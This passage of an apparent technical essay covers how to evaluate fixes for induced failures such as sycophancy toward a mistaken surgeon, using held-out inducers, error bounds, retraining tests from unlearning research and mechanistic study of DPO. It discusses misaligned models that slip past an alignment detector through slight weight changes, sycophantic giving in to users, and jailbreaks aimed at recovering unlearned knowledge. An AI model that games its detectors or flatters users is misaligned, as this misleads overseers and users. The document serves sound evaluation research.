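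With 900 independent prompts in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the broad fix's transfer ratio in the invented table would be roughly 0.79 to 0.96. That interval applies to only one held-out inducer. For claims about inducers in general, the sample size is four. If gains carried over to only half of all possible inducers and a developer picked four at random, all four rotations would still succeed one time in sixteen.

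A result of zero failures also needs an error margin. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. Zero failures in 300 trials thus gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. At a million similar conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and it will be too low if the judge misses failures.

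A developer may also want to know how many kinds of failure the search has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

$$P_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of failures found and $n_1$ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If a search finds 200 failures and 14 types appear only once, the chance is about 7%.

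The estimate covers only the kind of sample that the inducer produces. In the earlier example with three modes, an inducer that never reaches mode C would soon give an estimate near zero, although C accounts for a third of natural failures. The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent draws from an unchanging source. A search that penalises its earlier strategies breaks that assumption, so the developer should apply the formula within one round of the search. The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts failures into types, because $n_1$ will be large if every new wording counts as a type and zero if "gives in to the user" is a single type.

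### How a held-out test gets used up

Suppose a developer keeps changing the recipe until the results under the held-out inducer are good. That inducer no longer counts as held out, because the developer has used its results to choose the recipe.

Some of the resulting bias is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' best score is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results. If 150 recipes all left a true failure rate of 20% and each were tested on 300 prompts, the best would appear to fail only about 14% of the time. Testing on new prompts from the same inducer would correct this error, but finding out whether the winning recipe happens to suit that inducer requires a different one.

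Using a test to choose between models does less damage than training on it, according to *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025). In MacDermott's example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

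If the developer adds the test to the training loss, training will probably make the slight change that lets a misaligned model pass, so the chance of an aligned model stays at about 10%. If the developer instead runs the test only at the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, the chance rises to 50%, because out of every 100 ideas, 9 give aligned models that pass and 9 give misaligned models that pass. This requires more training, since only 18% of ideas pass and the developer will need five or six attempts on average.

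The 50% figure assumes that developers draw ideas blindly. MacDermott notes that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and aim for the highest score, which makes overfitting possible. Chen and colleagues' agents worked this way on their scored benchmarks, reading a shared leaderboard before each proposal. The gain is also small when the test is weak or success is rare. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that an idea worked to about 2%. A commenter on the essay adds that ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

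A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, objects to treating training and validation as entirely separate. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so a developer is always training on some and holding others back. What the developer holds back determines how well alignment can be measured afterwards and how much retraining will cost. On this view, a weak test may be more useful as training data than as a check, while a test that is hard to replace should be kept out of training.

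A sensible plan for the surgeon experiment has six inducers instead of four. Four go through the rotation with the recipe fixed in advance. The developer uses the fifth to choose between recipes and runs the sixth only once, on the selected model. Chen and colleagues similarly kept their audit separate from the benchmark they used for selection. If the developer changes the recipe after seeing the result from the sixth inducer, they need a seventh.

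### Retraining the model to fail

A fix can be broad and still be fragile. The model might hold to 27 in every test, then start giving in again after a customer fine-tunes it for an unrelated purpose. To test for this, a developer can briefly retrain the repaired model and measure how soon the failure returns. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, in which researchers train a model to lose particular facts or skills, and habits such as sycophancy may behave differently.

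Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that prompts fail to bring out. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers made the open model Yi-6B forget a body of knowledge on which it had scored 78.9. They then tried to recover it with jailbreaks, other hostile prompts, worked examples in the prompt, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. The model never scored above 0.03 with any of these methods, but retraining brought the score back to 78.2. A developer who tested only with held-out prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

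The retraining examples should be separate from the test examples. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used five methods, including DPO, to remove facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It then retrained the model on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it on the others, which also came back to a substantial degree. A similar test for sycophancy would retrain the model on examples of surgeons who are wrong about some facts, then test it with other facts and with the colleagues.

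It also matters how easily the same retraining would produce the failure in a comparable model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports on edits that made a model stop completing a memorised secret. After training on the secret itself, the edited models recovered it in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. The unedited model took two steps to reach the same level of confidence, so none of the edits made the secret much harder to recover.

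*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that such tests have a basic weakness, because retraining may teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it had kept. For example, fifty conversations in which the assistant gives in to a surgeon could make almost any model more sycophantic. The number of examples needed also depends on their format, and tends to be smaller when they look like the unlearning data. A cleaner test is to retrain on ordinary conversations that contain no disagreement. If the failure returns, the new data can't have supplied it directly.

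A model may also resist retraining because its general abilities are damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Two versions whose internal changes were mostly confined to the target subject regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Versions with large changes elsewhere regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. The developer should therefore check general ability before treating resistance to retraining as a good sign.

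Enough retraining can restore almost anything a fix removes, so measuring how much retraining it takes is more informative than a pass or fail. *DETER* (2026) measured how many tokens of medical text it took to bring a model back to the level of one trained without any restriction. Suppressing medical learning during the original training made recovery substantially slower than filtering out medical text did, and slower than unlearning afterwards. Correcting a finished model with preference pairs is closer to unlearning, so a developer should not expect the fix to be especially durable.

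Even a behaviour's quick return does not show that its original cause survived. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers built a change of behaviour into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning often brought the old behaviour back, but it did so in another way, without reversing the edit. About 93% of the change that fine-tuning made along the edited direction pointed away from the change that would have undone the edit.

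### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what training changed inside the model. Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models to be less toxic on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They produced both texts with a steering technique called PPLM, so the rejected texts were induced failures. After training, the models no longer produced toxic text on the test prompts, but they still had the components that promote it. DPO had learned a small offset, spread over many layers, that kept the model's activations out of the regions that trigger toxic output. Lee and colleagues could undo the effect of the training by reactivating those components.

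Later work suggests that DPO partly strengthens something the model could already do. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studies a model trained with DPO to follow a supplied document when it conflicts with what the model remembers. On 137 questions, the untrained model followed the document 46.7% of the time and the trained model 75.9%. Pushing the untrained model's activations along a direction it already had raised its rate to 58.4%. That increase is 40% of the gain from DPO, and this one direction did not account for the other 60%.

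A developer could adapt that test to a held-out inducer. They would average the change that DPO made to the model's activations on prompts with the trained inducers, add this average to the untrained model's activations, and measure failures under the held-out inducer. If failures fall about as far as they did after training, the training mostly applied one general shift. That shift will probably also act when the surgeon is right, so good transfer of this kind is a reason to look closely at the matched cases.

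*MetaSteer* (2026) explains why a single shift has limits. To a first approximation, DPO adds the same direction $d^\star$ to the activations whatever the prompt:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x)\approx h_0(x)+\alpha\,d^\star$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the original activation for prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. The underlying mathematics is exact only at the point where the chosen and rejected answers first differ, and it does not guarantee a common direction when the words that distinguish the answers vary from pair to pair. A fixed direction also can't represent every context-dependent behaviour, and telling a mistaken surgeon from a correct one depends heavily on context.

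An analysis of only the largest weight changes could also miss the ones that help a fix reach a held-out inducer. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) separates the change in a model's weights into a few dominant directions and a long tail of weak ones. The dominant directions largely controlled how the finished model behaved. But training restricted to those directions did not recover the full result, and the shortfall was most evident in situations unlike the training data.
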